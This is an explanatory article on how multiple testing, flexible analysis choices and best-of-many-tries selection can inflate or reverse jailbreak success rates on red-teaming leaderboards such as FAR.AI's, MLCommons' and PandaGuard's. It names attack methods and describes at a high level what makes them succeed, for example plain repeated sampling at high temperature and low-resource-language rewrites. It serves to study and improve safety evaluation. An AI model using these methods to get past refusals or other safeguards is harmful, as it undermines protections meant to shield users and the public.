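# Multiple testing and researcher degrees of freedom in automated red-teaming leaderboards

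## How automated red-teaming leaderboards produce a score

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. The usual attack on a large language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have also built programs that generate the attacks, send them to a model and grade the replies. An automated red-teaming leaderboard is a public table that ranks attack methods, or the models they attack, by how often the attacks succeed.

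Leaderboard rankings matter because a new attack method earns attention by scoring above older ones. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard of models in July 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that governments could require the accompanying security standard in public procurement.

Some of the wins in these tables may be false wins, meaning reported advantages that would not hold on new requests, in new runs or under a correct judge. Two familiar problems in experimental science, multiple testing and researcher degrees of freedom, can produce them. Multiple testing means making many comparisons at once, which raises the odds that at least one looks impressive by luck. Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices that an evaluator leaves open and can settle after seeing results. Following one score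 from start to finish shows where each problem can arise.

### From a request to a rank

Every score begins with a list of objectives, which are the harmful requests or goals that an attack tries to get the target model (the model under attack) to fulfil. The lists are short. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the commonly used ones at 100 to 500 prompts and cites evaluations that ran on subsets of 40 or 50.

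The attack turns each objective into a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, write the chain in three lines:

- attack prompt = T(objective)
- response = M(attack prompt)
- success, if Judge(response, objective) = true

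The judge receives the original objective, not the attack prompt, because the rewriting T can change the wording so much that the prompt no longer shows what the attacker wanted.

Each letter stands for several choices. T covers a method's settings as well as its name. Most methods have adjustable parts, such as a template, a number of steps or a helper model that writes the prompts. One complete setting of those parts is an attack configuration. Many methods also make random choices, which a number called the seed fixes for a given run. Evaluators can hold some of this constant. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the same helper, a small Llama model, for every attack that needs one, so that a difference in scores would come from the method and not from a better helper.

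M also includes any filters that a company hosting its own model puts around it, and the level of reasoning effort at which the model runs. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 at high effort throughout for FAR.AI's leaderboard, but first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium. This difference doesn't undermine their ranking, because it made the attacks easier against the two models that withstood them.

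The score also depends on the response budget, which is the number of responses an attack may collect from the target for each objective. Beyer and colleagues distinguish "single-trial" methods, which refine one prompt and test it once, from "many-trial" methods, which keep querying the target until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. Success rates measured under different budgets are not directly comparable.

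Judges also vary. PandaGuard's rule-based judge looks for stock refusal phrases at the start of a response and counts everything else as a success. Its model-based judges grade from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. Timm and colleagues require three automated graders to agree, one for compliance with the request, one for relevance and one for how much of the expected harmful content the response contains. All of these judges make mistakes, and some failed attacks are counted as successes.

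The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objectives on which the judge counts a success, under a stated number of tries. If an attack succeeds on 75 objectives out of 150, its ASR is 50%. Sorting the ASRs gives the ranks, which don't show how far apart the scores are. In the PandaGuard results, the best attack method averaged 24% across models, and the next two averaged 15% and 13%. The nine-point gap and the two-point gap each become a difference of one rank.

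### Boards that rank attacks and boards that rank models

A leaderboard's results can be arranged in a grid with one row for each attack, one column for each target model, and an attack success rate (ASR) in every cell. Averaging each row ranks the attacks, with higher scores being better, and averaging each column ranks the models, with lower scores being better. Both rankings depend on which attacks and models the evaluator chose to include.

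Beijing-AISI's PandaGuard board, the *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard*, shows results by model, attack or defence, with a choice of four judges. The published study behind it tested 19 attack methods against 49 models on 100 objectives, ten in each of ten categories of harm. Without added defences, the average attack success rate was below 3% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and above 20% for DeepSeek-R1.

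FAR.AI's board ranks only models, by the estimated cost of finding a "universal jailbreak" for each. Timm and colleagues assembled 360 objectives, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). They also built 1,500 attack variants, of which a program drew 1,000 at random from a large space of combinations and an experienced red-teamer specified 500. Testing every variant on every objective would have cost too much, so they tested in stages. In each domain, they first tried every variant on eight objectives. Variants that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 new objectives, and those that succeeded on at least half of these went on to all 72. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The random pool yielded 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1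 Pro, from which the team estimated that finding one costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The pool yielded none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the board gives a lower bound of roughly $14,000 for both.

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, also has a jailbreak benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 264 objectives, 24 for each of eleven hazards. Every model answered each objective in plain form and in several versions disguised by different attacks, and the judge scored all the answers. Across all models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain versions to 18.65% for the disguised ones. The benchmark grades models instead of ranking them. Each grade depends on the model's unsafe share divided by that of a fixed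 reference model. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", for instance, and 3 or more is "Poor". The reference model's share is also measured, so an error in it would shift every other model's ratio in the same direction. MLCommons reports only broad categories of attack and keeps the individual methods secret so that developers cannot train against them.

| Board | Described by | What it orders | Objectives | Attacks | Figure behind the order |
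|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard | Timm and colleagues | 4 models | 360 | 1,500 variants | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 | Maple and colleagues | 8 models, in grade bands | 264 | 11 | Unsafe share relative to a reference model |
| PandaGuard board | Shen and colleagues | 49 models, 19 attacks | 100 | 19 | ASR under one of four judges |

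### What chance does to a proportion

An ASR is a proportion, so the statistics of coin tosses and opinion polls apply to it. Take the attack with 75 successes on 150 objectives. Another 150 objectives of the same kind would have given a slightly different count. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. For a proportion p measured on n independent objectives it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/150) ≈ 0.041,

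or about four percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a recipe that, over many repetitions of the whole exercise, captures the true value 95% of the time. The quick recipe goes 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score. Beyer and colleagues use a more exact one for this same case and get 41.7% to 58.3%. An attack with a reported ASR of 50% could therefore quite easily be a 43% attack or a 57% attack. Precision is also expensive, because n sits under a square root: halving the standard error takes four times as many objectives.

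Leaderboards make comparisons. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no real difference between two methods or two models. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists. A test with a threshold of 0.05 produces a false positive in about 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true.

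Beyer and colleagues tested a 2024 claim by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI that the model o1 improved on existing models both by refusing harmful requests more reliably and by refusing harmless ones less often. Beyer's team read the scores for o1 and a rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, off a published chart. On 313 harmful requests, o1 behaved correctly 274 times and Claude 247 times, a gap of almost nine percentage points, or about 2.9 standard errors (p ≈ 0.004). On 250 harmless requests, the counts were 232 and 222, a gap of four percentage points that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). The public datasets alone therefore did not support both parts of the claim, but Beyer's team accepts it because OpenAI had also tested on larger internal datasets.

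A p-value of 0.12 does not show that two models are equal. The test may have lacked power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Timm and colleagues include a power calculation in their cost estimate. In it, an attacker wants to confirm that a variant succeeds on more than 75% of a domain's requests. The attacker accepts a 5% risk of approving a variant whose true success rate is exactly 75%, and wants an 80% chance of recognising one whose true rate is 85%. This requires 103 samples, and a variant passes only if it succeeds on at least about 82% of them.

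The leaderboard's own final round is looser. It requires 54 successes out of 72 objectives per domain, so a variant with a true success rate of exactly 75% passes about half the time. This matters when judging whether one particular variant is universal, but it hardly affects the contrast between 63 universal jailbreaks and none.

### Comparing on the same objectives

When two attacks run on the same objectives, they can be compared more precisely than by their totals alone. Suppose attack A succeeds on 75 of 150 objectives and attack B on 87. An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as if they came from separate lists of objectives and gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is not statistically significant.

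A paired comparison identifies the objectives on which two attacks have different outcomes. Suppose both succeed on 70 objectives, A alone on 5 and B alone on 17. Only the 22 objectives with different outcomes help show which attack is better. If the attacks were equally good, each of these would be a coin toss, and a split of 17 to 5 or more uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, which suggests that B is better. But the same totals could also come from 40 shared successes, 35 for A alone and 47 for B alone, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than 20% of the time. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a leaderboard prints only 50% and 58%.

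Pairing helps more when the same objectives tend to be easy for both methods. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired test needs a gap of 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. HumanEval tests ability, however, and the results of different attacks on guarded models may not be as strongly correlated.

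Pairing also fits badly into a ranked list because it yields an error margin for each pair of entries, while the list has room for only one per entry. Wang points out that reducing the pairwise margins to one per entry always loses information.

### Noise relative to what

So far, "chance" has mostly meant chance in which objectives were included on the list. There are other kinds, and a margin of error means little unless readers know which kind it covers.

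In Wang's example, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Both always give the same answer to the same question, so B wins by two every time the test is repeated. The result is exact for these 100 questions, but it is very weak evidence about questions of this kind in general, because each score would move by about five points on a new set of 100. People who disagree about whether B is "really" better are disagreeing about the estimand, the quantity that a score is meant to estimate.

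For a red-teaming score there are at least three things an evaluator could redo. New objectives would show what Wang calls data noise. New seeds on the old objectives would show prediction noise, the variation in what a model produces for a fixed question (in red-teaming, the attack's own random choices add to it). For a single score the two add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

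Judging the same responses again would reveal a third kind of noise, because a language-model judge can grade the same text differently each time. If an evaluator runs an attack five times on one list of objectives and reports the spread, that spread includes variation from the random seeds and the judge, but not from which objectives happened to be on the list. More runs reduce the prediction noise, but reducing the data noise requires more objectives.

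Sometimes the fixed list is the right target. A developer who needs to know whether a patched model still answers 264 specific prompts can run them, and sampling of objectives is not a concern. But these boards have names that refer to "security" or resistance to jailbreaks, which are broader than any list of prompts.

The published margins of error do not always extend that far. Timm and colleagues report 95% intervals for their counts of universal jailbreaks. For 63 jailbreaks found among 1,000 random variants, the standard formula gives an interval of roughly 50 to 80. That interval accounts for variation from drawing other attack variants against the same objectives, but not for how the count would change with other objectives. The $14,000 bound works the same way. The team found nothing in 1,000 random draws, which supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 3 in 1,000 for that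 pool of attacks, and then converted this rate into a price. FAR.AI is careful in its announcement to describe the board as a floor and "not a clean bill of health".

The MLCommons figures for single hazards can rest on very few unsafe responses. Maple and colleagues report that 1.56% of responses to undisguised requests about violent crime were unsafe, which is three of the 192 responses that eight models gave to 24 prompts. The 192 responses are not independent, because all eight models answered the same prompts. The prompts were also not a random sample of requests about violent crime. The team kept requests that most models in a screening round had answered safely and at least two had not, and reviewers then picked the short, direct ones. The standard formula assumes random sampling, so it can only be a rough guide here.

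MLCommons did not publish results for each model on each hazard, partly because its judge returns only a yes or no, without a measure of confidence. Any margin of error would have accounted for sampling error but not for uncertainty in the judge's answers.

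## Choices that an evaluator can make after seeing results

A margin of error is valid only if the evaluator would have calculated the score the same way whatever the responses were. Evaluators rarely fix their method that firmly in advance. After seeing the responses, they can still change the judge, leave out some objectives or rerun the attack with another template, and can give a good reason for each change.

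Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. In the psychology experiments they discussed, researchers decide whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which groups to compare and what to control for. Often no single answer is right. In about 30 articles they looked through, researchers who measured reaction times discarded responses as "too slow" at cut-offs ranging from one to five seconds. Each cut-off is defensible, so a researcher can pick one after seeing which gives the clearest result and still justify it sincerely.

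"False-Positive Psychology" (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) demonstrates the effect of flexible analysis with a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's date of birth, so this result was a false positive.

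They also simulated thousands of random datasets with no real effect, analysed each in several ways, and counted how often at least one analysis gave p < 0.05. Testing each of two outcome measures and their average raised this rate from the usual 5% to 9.5%. Combining freedom over outcomes, sample size, control variables and groups raised it to 60.7%.

The 9.5% false-positive rate is lower than the 14.3% chance of getting at least one false positive from three unrelated tests. The two measures were correlated, so the tests tended to agree. Red-teaming scores are also typically correlated, which reduces the extra false positives but does not eliminate them.

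### Open choices, p-hacking and fraud

Researcher degrees of freedom are opportunities, and having them is not misconduct. People sometimes confuse them with three practices.

P-hacking means running one analysis after another until one gives a significant result, and then reporting only that one. A red-teaming version would be to grade the same responses with five judges and publish only the scores from the judge that gives the new attack its biggest lead. Simmons and colleagues think p-hacking usually comes from unclear standards and a wish for a positive result, without any intent to deceive.

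Inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results is called HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", a term the psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced in 1998. Suppose a team wants to show that its attack is stronger in general, finds that it is stronger only on cyber objectives, and writes the paper as if it had set out to study those objectives. Even if every number is correct, the paper misleads readers by implying that the team predicted the pattern.

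Fraud means making up or altering data, for example by recording successes that never happened. Simmons and colleagues propose that researchers disclose their choices more fully, but they say this will not stop deliberate deception.

### One reported analysis can hide many

A researcher who has run only one analysis may feel that none of this applies. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that it can. Write y for the data, φ for the choices that go into an analysis and T for the resulting test. Three situations then look alike in a published paper:

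- T(y; φ): the researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but different data would have led to a different test.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken believe that researchers commonly run a single test, but let the data influence which test they choose, and that these researchers take criticism of this as an accusation of running many tests. Gelman and Loken therefore regret having used words like "fishing".

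A red-teaming example shows why a single test is not safe. Suppose that two attacks are equally good, and an evaluator compares them on cyber objectives and on an equally long list of chemical ones. The gap happens to be larger for cyber. The evaluator reasons that cyber is where such attacks matter most, and runs one significance test, on the cyber objectives. By itself, each gap has a 5% chance of passing the threshold by luck. But the evaluator would have tested the chemical objectives if the larger gap had been there, so the real chance of a false positive is

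1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

The evaluator would have run the other test in about half of all repetitions of the study, and the p-value does not account for this.

*Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, includes a question from Michael Wiebe, an economics student who thought forking paths sounded like ordinary multiple testing. The arithmetic is the same, but the extra tests were never run, so they don't appear in any log file and the evaluator can truthfully report running only one test.

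Gelman and Loken argue that researchers who use p-values can be criticised for what they would have done with other data, because a p-value already involves a claim about data that did not occur. They accept that this kind of criticism is odd. Some researchers answer that they would have made exactly the same choices whatever the data. Gelman and Loken doubt this, partly because studies on the same topic make different choices. Two papers on women's menstrual cycles, published in the same psychology journal in 2013, both reported a significant effect, but one compared days 6–14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest.

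Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with the view that a paper should report what the researchers found, including what they did not expect, but point out that the p-value then loses its usual meaning and the result is exploratory. Preregistration avoids this problem because evaluators fix their choices before seeing the results.

The problem matters most when real differences are small and measurements are noisy. If one attack succeeds on 3% of objectives and another on 80%, few defensible choices of subset will change their ranking. A lead of five percentage points on 100 objectives is much easier to produce or remove through the choice of subset.

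### Multiplying out the choices

Take one attack method with four templates, three seeds, three judges and three reasonable subsets of objectives. It has

4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108

possible scores. Obtaining them all is cheaper than it sounds. The evaluator needs 12 runs, one for each combination of template and seed. Every judge can then grade the same saved responses, and each subset is just a selection from the full list (unless the attack itself consults the judge while it runs). The choices that are easiest to revisit after seeing results are therefore the judge and the subset.

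A reported win compares two methods, so the evaluator's choices for both matter. If the rival method also has four templates and three seeds, and the evaluator fairly uses the same judge and subset for both methods, there are 9 × 12 × 12 = 1,296 possible comparisons. Many will agree closely because they share responses, so there are far fewer than 1,296 independent chances of a false win. A separate calculation is needed to estimate how much the best of many overlapping scores overstates the truth.

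Besides the template, seed, judge and subset, evaluators choose the number of tries, the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is), the system message (standing instructions placed before the user's request), the maximum response length and how to treat failed runs. Two options for each of these five additional choices would raise the number of scores from 108 to 3,456.

Social scientists have tried to measure the effect of such choices by giving many independent teams the same data and question. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping analytic choices, reports that in one such study, by Breznau and colleagues in 2022, the choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation between results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. A written list of choices may therefore miss much of what makes two evaluations differ.

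Researchers can also run many defensible analyses and publish all the results, an approach called multiverse or specification-curve analysis. AI agents make this much less laborious. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports 4,392 analyses that agents produced from one survey dataset on immigration and support for welfare. Some analytical choices consistently shifted the conclusion, and agents assigned opposing viewpoints did not make those choices at random. An evaluator could likewise use agents to search through thousands of red-teaming scores for a favourable one.

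### How far single choices move a score

A choice can change every score on a leaderboard without creating a false win. If a lenient judge adds ten points to every attack's score, the ranking stays the same. A false win can occur when a choice affects two methods differently, or when a reader compares scores from two papers whose evaluators made different choices.

Beyer and colleagues measured how small differences in implementation affect the ASR by running one attack against Llama 3.1 8B on the same 100 objectives in six setups. The setups differed in details such as the model's numerical precision and the exact formatting of the conversation, and a researcher might have used any of them in good faith. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% in the five setups with a system message and was 47% in the one without.

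With 100 objectives, each score has a standard error of around four points, so some of the spread from 71% to 85% may be chance, but the drop to 47% is too large to be chance. An attack paper and a replication could honestly report 85% and 47% for the same attack on the same model.

The effect of a system message is also hard to predict. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, switched parts of the prompt on and off for seven models, using 520 objectives. Removing a system message that asked for caution and harmlessness raised one attack's ASR against Llama 3 from 1.5% to 6.5%. Beyer's team had found that removing a system message lowered ASR, but with a different attack and a slightly newer model. A reader therefore cannot apply a standard correction for the presence or absence of a system message.

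Machado and colleagues found a much larger effect when they removed an optional instruction from the prompt. Against one model, the ASR fell from 96% to zero. This example is less worrying because much of the attack's success depended on the instruction, and a careful paper would mention it. But not all papers report carefully. The same team surveyed 40 papers on language-model safety and found that about 10% used any statistical methods to analyse the ASR. That share would halve without two papers that used statistics for other purposes.

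Evaluators can also choose to test only a subset of the prompts in a collection. Beyer and colleagues list published subsets ranging from 40 to 159 prompts. Researchers usually cut a collection down because they have limited computing power, want harder requests or want to remove poor ones. The papers often explain little or nothing about how the researchers selected the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they did so before or after seeing scores.

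The choice of subset can matter a great deal because models comply with some kinds of request much more often than others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to models without using any attack. The 112 requests for copyrighted text had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%, and contributed nearly six percentage points to the overall rate. An evaluator could sensibly exclude them because copyright infringement is not what people usually mean by dangerous content, or keep them because they are part of a standard benchmark.

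To study randomness, Larsen ran four models at four temperatures with five seeds each, so every request received 20 responses per model. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests did not get the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) every time. Some of these changes cancel out in the overall rate, so choosing a favourable seed moves it less than one might expect from the figures for single requests.

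Temperature can have a larger effect on an attack's total. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) points out that the published evaluations of three well-known attacks used temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. In its experiments, one attack's ASR rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1, so a comparison at temperature 0 would have made that attack look almost useless.

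Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), however, conclude in *The Great Pretender* that several of these choices change attacks' scores but not their ranking. They tested four attacks while varying seeds, temperatures and the number of times a judge must call a response harmful before it counts. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points but did not change the ranking. Changing the seed or the target's temperature did not change it either.

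That conclusion is plausible for a threshold that applies equally to every attack. But the test used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved a score by ten points, and in one setup the scores from different seeds spread over 50 points. Attacks with very different scores may still keep their order, but the experiment is weak evidence about attacks with similar scores.

### The best configuration and the average one

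Papers on new attacks often report one configuration of their own method and compare it with one configuration of each older method. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a separate work from the MLCommons benchmark, propose reporting the whole range. Their Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration with the average:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

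A value of 0 means that all configurations perform equally well. A value near 1 means that the best one is highly unusual.

For one attack on the model Mistral-7B, they tried six values for each of two settings, or 36 configurations, on 100 objectives. The best reached 81% and the mean was 15.9%, so

VSM = (81 − 15.9) / 81 ≈ 0.80.

The best score was about five times the average. The VSM for the same attack was 0.84 and 0.86 on two other models. A second attack was less sensitive to configuration. On Mistral-7B, its best score across nine configurations was 69% and its mean was 39.7%, which gives a VSM of 0.42.

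The VSM of 0.80 depends heavily on which configurations went into the average. The six configurations that share one value of one setting average 66% success, while the other 30 average 6%. If the team had tested only those six, the VSM would have been about 0.19. Deciding which configurations to include is therefore another researcher degree of freedom.

The successful value leaves the text of the request unchanged, so the method's "best configuration" skips the attack's characteristic step, which is changing that text. A table that printed only the method's name and 81% would mislead readers about what had worked.

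Maple and colleagues ask researchers to report the mean and the union coverage, which is the share of objectives on which at least one configuration succeeds, alongside the best configuration's score. In their view, the strongest argument against this proposal is that attackers will use the best configuration, so its score is the one that matters.

The objection is partly right about false wins. A high VSM does not show that the best score is a fluke. Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference between 81% and the zeros elsewhere in the grid, and an attacker who knew about the good setting would use it. But the top two configurations scored 81% and 80%, and their order could easily be due to luck.

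The choice of a rival's configuration is a more serious risk. Across nine configurations, the second attack's ASR on Mistral-7B ranged from 17% to 69%. A new method with an ASR of 50% would beat six of them and lose to the three that allowed the most rounds of refinement. An author who tuned the new method carefully and ran the older one with fewer rounds could report a 30-point win without misreporting any number.

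### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, examined several of these choices in one study. They ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) on the same 50 requests, and applied three judges:

- Keyword matching works like PandaGuard's rule-based judge, but looks for refusal phrases anywhere in the response.
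- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between responses, gives a risk score and counts anything above 0.5.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, follows written criteria from an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT. It considers whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

Each attack has 150 results, one for each pair of request and model. The ASRs below are calculated over all 150 from the study's counts.

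| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Language model with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

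The low-resource language attacks rank first under two judges and last under the third. The team read the 50 final Vicuna responses that the classifier's scorer had selected and found that 31 restated the request in English without answering it. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success.

DeepInception scores zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the language model, while the low-resource language attacks show the opposite pattern. Changing a threshold to raise or lower all scores together could not reconcile the two columns. An evaluator with all three sets of results could make a case for at least two different winners.

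The language-model judge fits the ordinary meaning of a successful attack better than keyword matching does, but nobody had checked its accuracy in this setting. Two of the attacks, PAP and PAIR, also used the judge's model, Qwen3-30B, to write prompts or guide their search, which might give them an advantage under this judge. PAP ranks first in the judge's column, but PAIR ranks only sixth, so the shared model cannot be a large advantage for every attack that uses it.

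In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues kept the same language-model judge but changed how many attempts two of the attacks received. Originally, DeepInception had one response per request and scored 32%, while rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. When they gave DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, turning rewriting's 32-point lead into a 50-point deficit.

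The experiment cannot show how much of this reversal came from the number of tries. Rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its responses, and each round of a search depends on the one before. Even the revised comparison did not equalize compute, because rewriting makes additional model calls to revise its prompts. A paper could reasonably use either protocol, and the choice would change which method wins.

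Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance for any of these differences. They ran the full experiment only once and had no independent validation of the language-model judge. The standard-error formula still gives a rough idea of how much the differences could vary by chance. If the requests were a random sample, the original lead would be about 3.4 standard errors and the later deficit about 5.9. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to which 50 requests were selected. However, the formula cannot rule out errors by the judge, and the result may not carry over to larger models.

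The team also tested Llama 2 without any attack. In the main experiment, none of the 50 plain requests got a successful response, whichever judge graded them. The researchers then asked for 100 answers to each request, keeping the same wording and the default temperature of 0.8. The share of requests with at least one successful answer rose to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model judge. One researcher, reading the answers informally, put the share at about 42%. Some of the answers that passed the keyword test were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

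## An attacker's many tries and an evaluator's selection

Some people would object that none of this selection matters. Real attackers also try many templates, seeds and wordings, and they keep whatever works. If a model gives way on the fortieth try, its 39 refusals are no comfort. The best result an evaluator can find would then seem to be the right one to report. Step by step, the argument is:

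1. An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.
2. A model's safety therefore depends on whether any try succeeds, not on how the average try does.
3. An evaluator's best result measures whether any try succeeds.
4. So evaluators should report the best result, and the method with the highest one is the best attack.

The claim about attackers is mostly true, although *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies limit how often a user can query a model and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. The claim about safety follows for anyone worried about a persistent attacker. The problem is the evaluator's "best result", which can mean several different things. This problem gets worse when someone uses a claim about one model to make a claim about two methods.

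### What many tries can prove

A single verified success proves that a vulnerability exists, no matter how many prompts the red-teamer tried first or how they chose them. No significance test is needed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) accept red-teaming as this kind of "existence proof" but criticize comparisons between attack success rates.

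The share of objectives on which an attack succeeds within K tries is also a legitimate estimand. Suppose each try on an objective has the same probability p of succeeding, and the tries are independent, so that one failure tells us nothing about the next try. All K tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1% on every try, the attack has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries and a 98% chance in 392.

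Real tries rarely fit the formula exactly. Many attacks revise their prompts after each refusal, so their tries are not independent. Objectives also differ in difficulty. If half of them have a 2% chance per try and the other half never succeed, the average is still 1%, but the ASR after 392 tries is about 50%, not the 98% the formula gives. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning, shows that putting an average probability into the formula can overstate success within K tries when tasks differ.

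Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how large the gap can be for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan measured success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100. Either some cases were much harder than others or the later attempts were too similar to the earlier ones.

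### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with an older attack called GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported ASRs of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

The two scores came from very different numbers of responses. For GCG, Huang's team ran the attack's search for 500 steps and then collected one response per objective. For their own method, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings of the model's sampling parameters, such as temperature, for a total of 392 per objective. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge graded that one.

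An attack with a 1% chance per try would score about 1% under the rule for GCG and up to 98% under the rule for Generation Exploitation. The 0.89 isn't quite the share of objectives with at least one success, because the scoring model could pick the wrong response. But when Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, having the judge pick the response instead made only a modest difference.

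They compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for patients on the old one. Nobody would accept the difference as evidence for the new drug, even if the trial were large enough to make it statistically significant. They call the missing condition conceptual coherence, which means that two ASRs are worth comparing only if comparing their estimands would be meaningful. Separately, the scores must be valid measurements of those estimands. Testing more objectives would make 0.89 and 0.31 more precise but would not make them comparable.

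They suggest that a fairer comparison would take 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced during its search and count a success if any of them worked. This could only raise GCG's score, but it's unclear by how much, because some of those prompts may be duplicates. Generation Exploitation might still win, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

Chouldechova's team also examined whether the 49 settings themselves mattered. They collected 49 responses under every setting for each of the same 100 objectives. On the 13B model, the ASR for a single response stayed at around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of objectives with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

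These two results are compatible because higher temperatures spread the successes over more objectives. Suppose attacks on one objective succeed 40% of the time and attacks on another never do. The single-response ASR is 20%, and 49 tries will almost certainly succeed on the first objective but never on the second. If attacks on both succeed 20% of the time, the single-response ASR is still 20%, but 49 tries will almost certainly succeed on both. So most of the advantage on this model came from combining varied responses with many tries. On the smaller 7B model, the single-response ASR rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves made some difference there.

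### Asking again as a baseline

If extra tries alone can produce a high score, an attack should have to beat plain repetition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, giving them about 50 tries per objective but giving the unchanged requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the same 160 requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

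The best attack in Chu's comparison scored 0.88 on that model, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others scored below 0.6. On these figures, repetition would beat most of the attacks.

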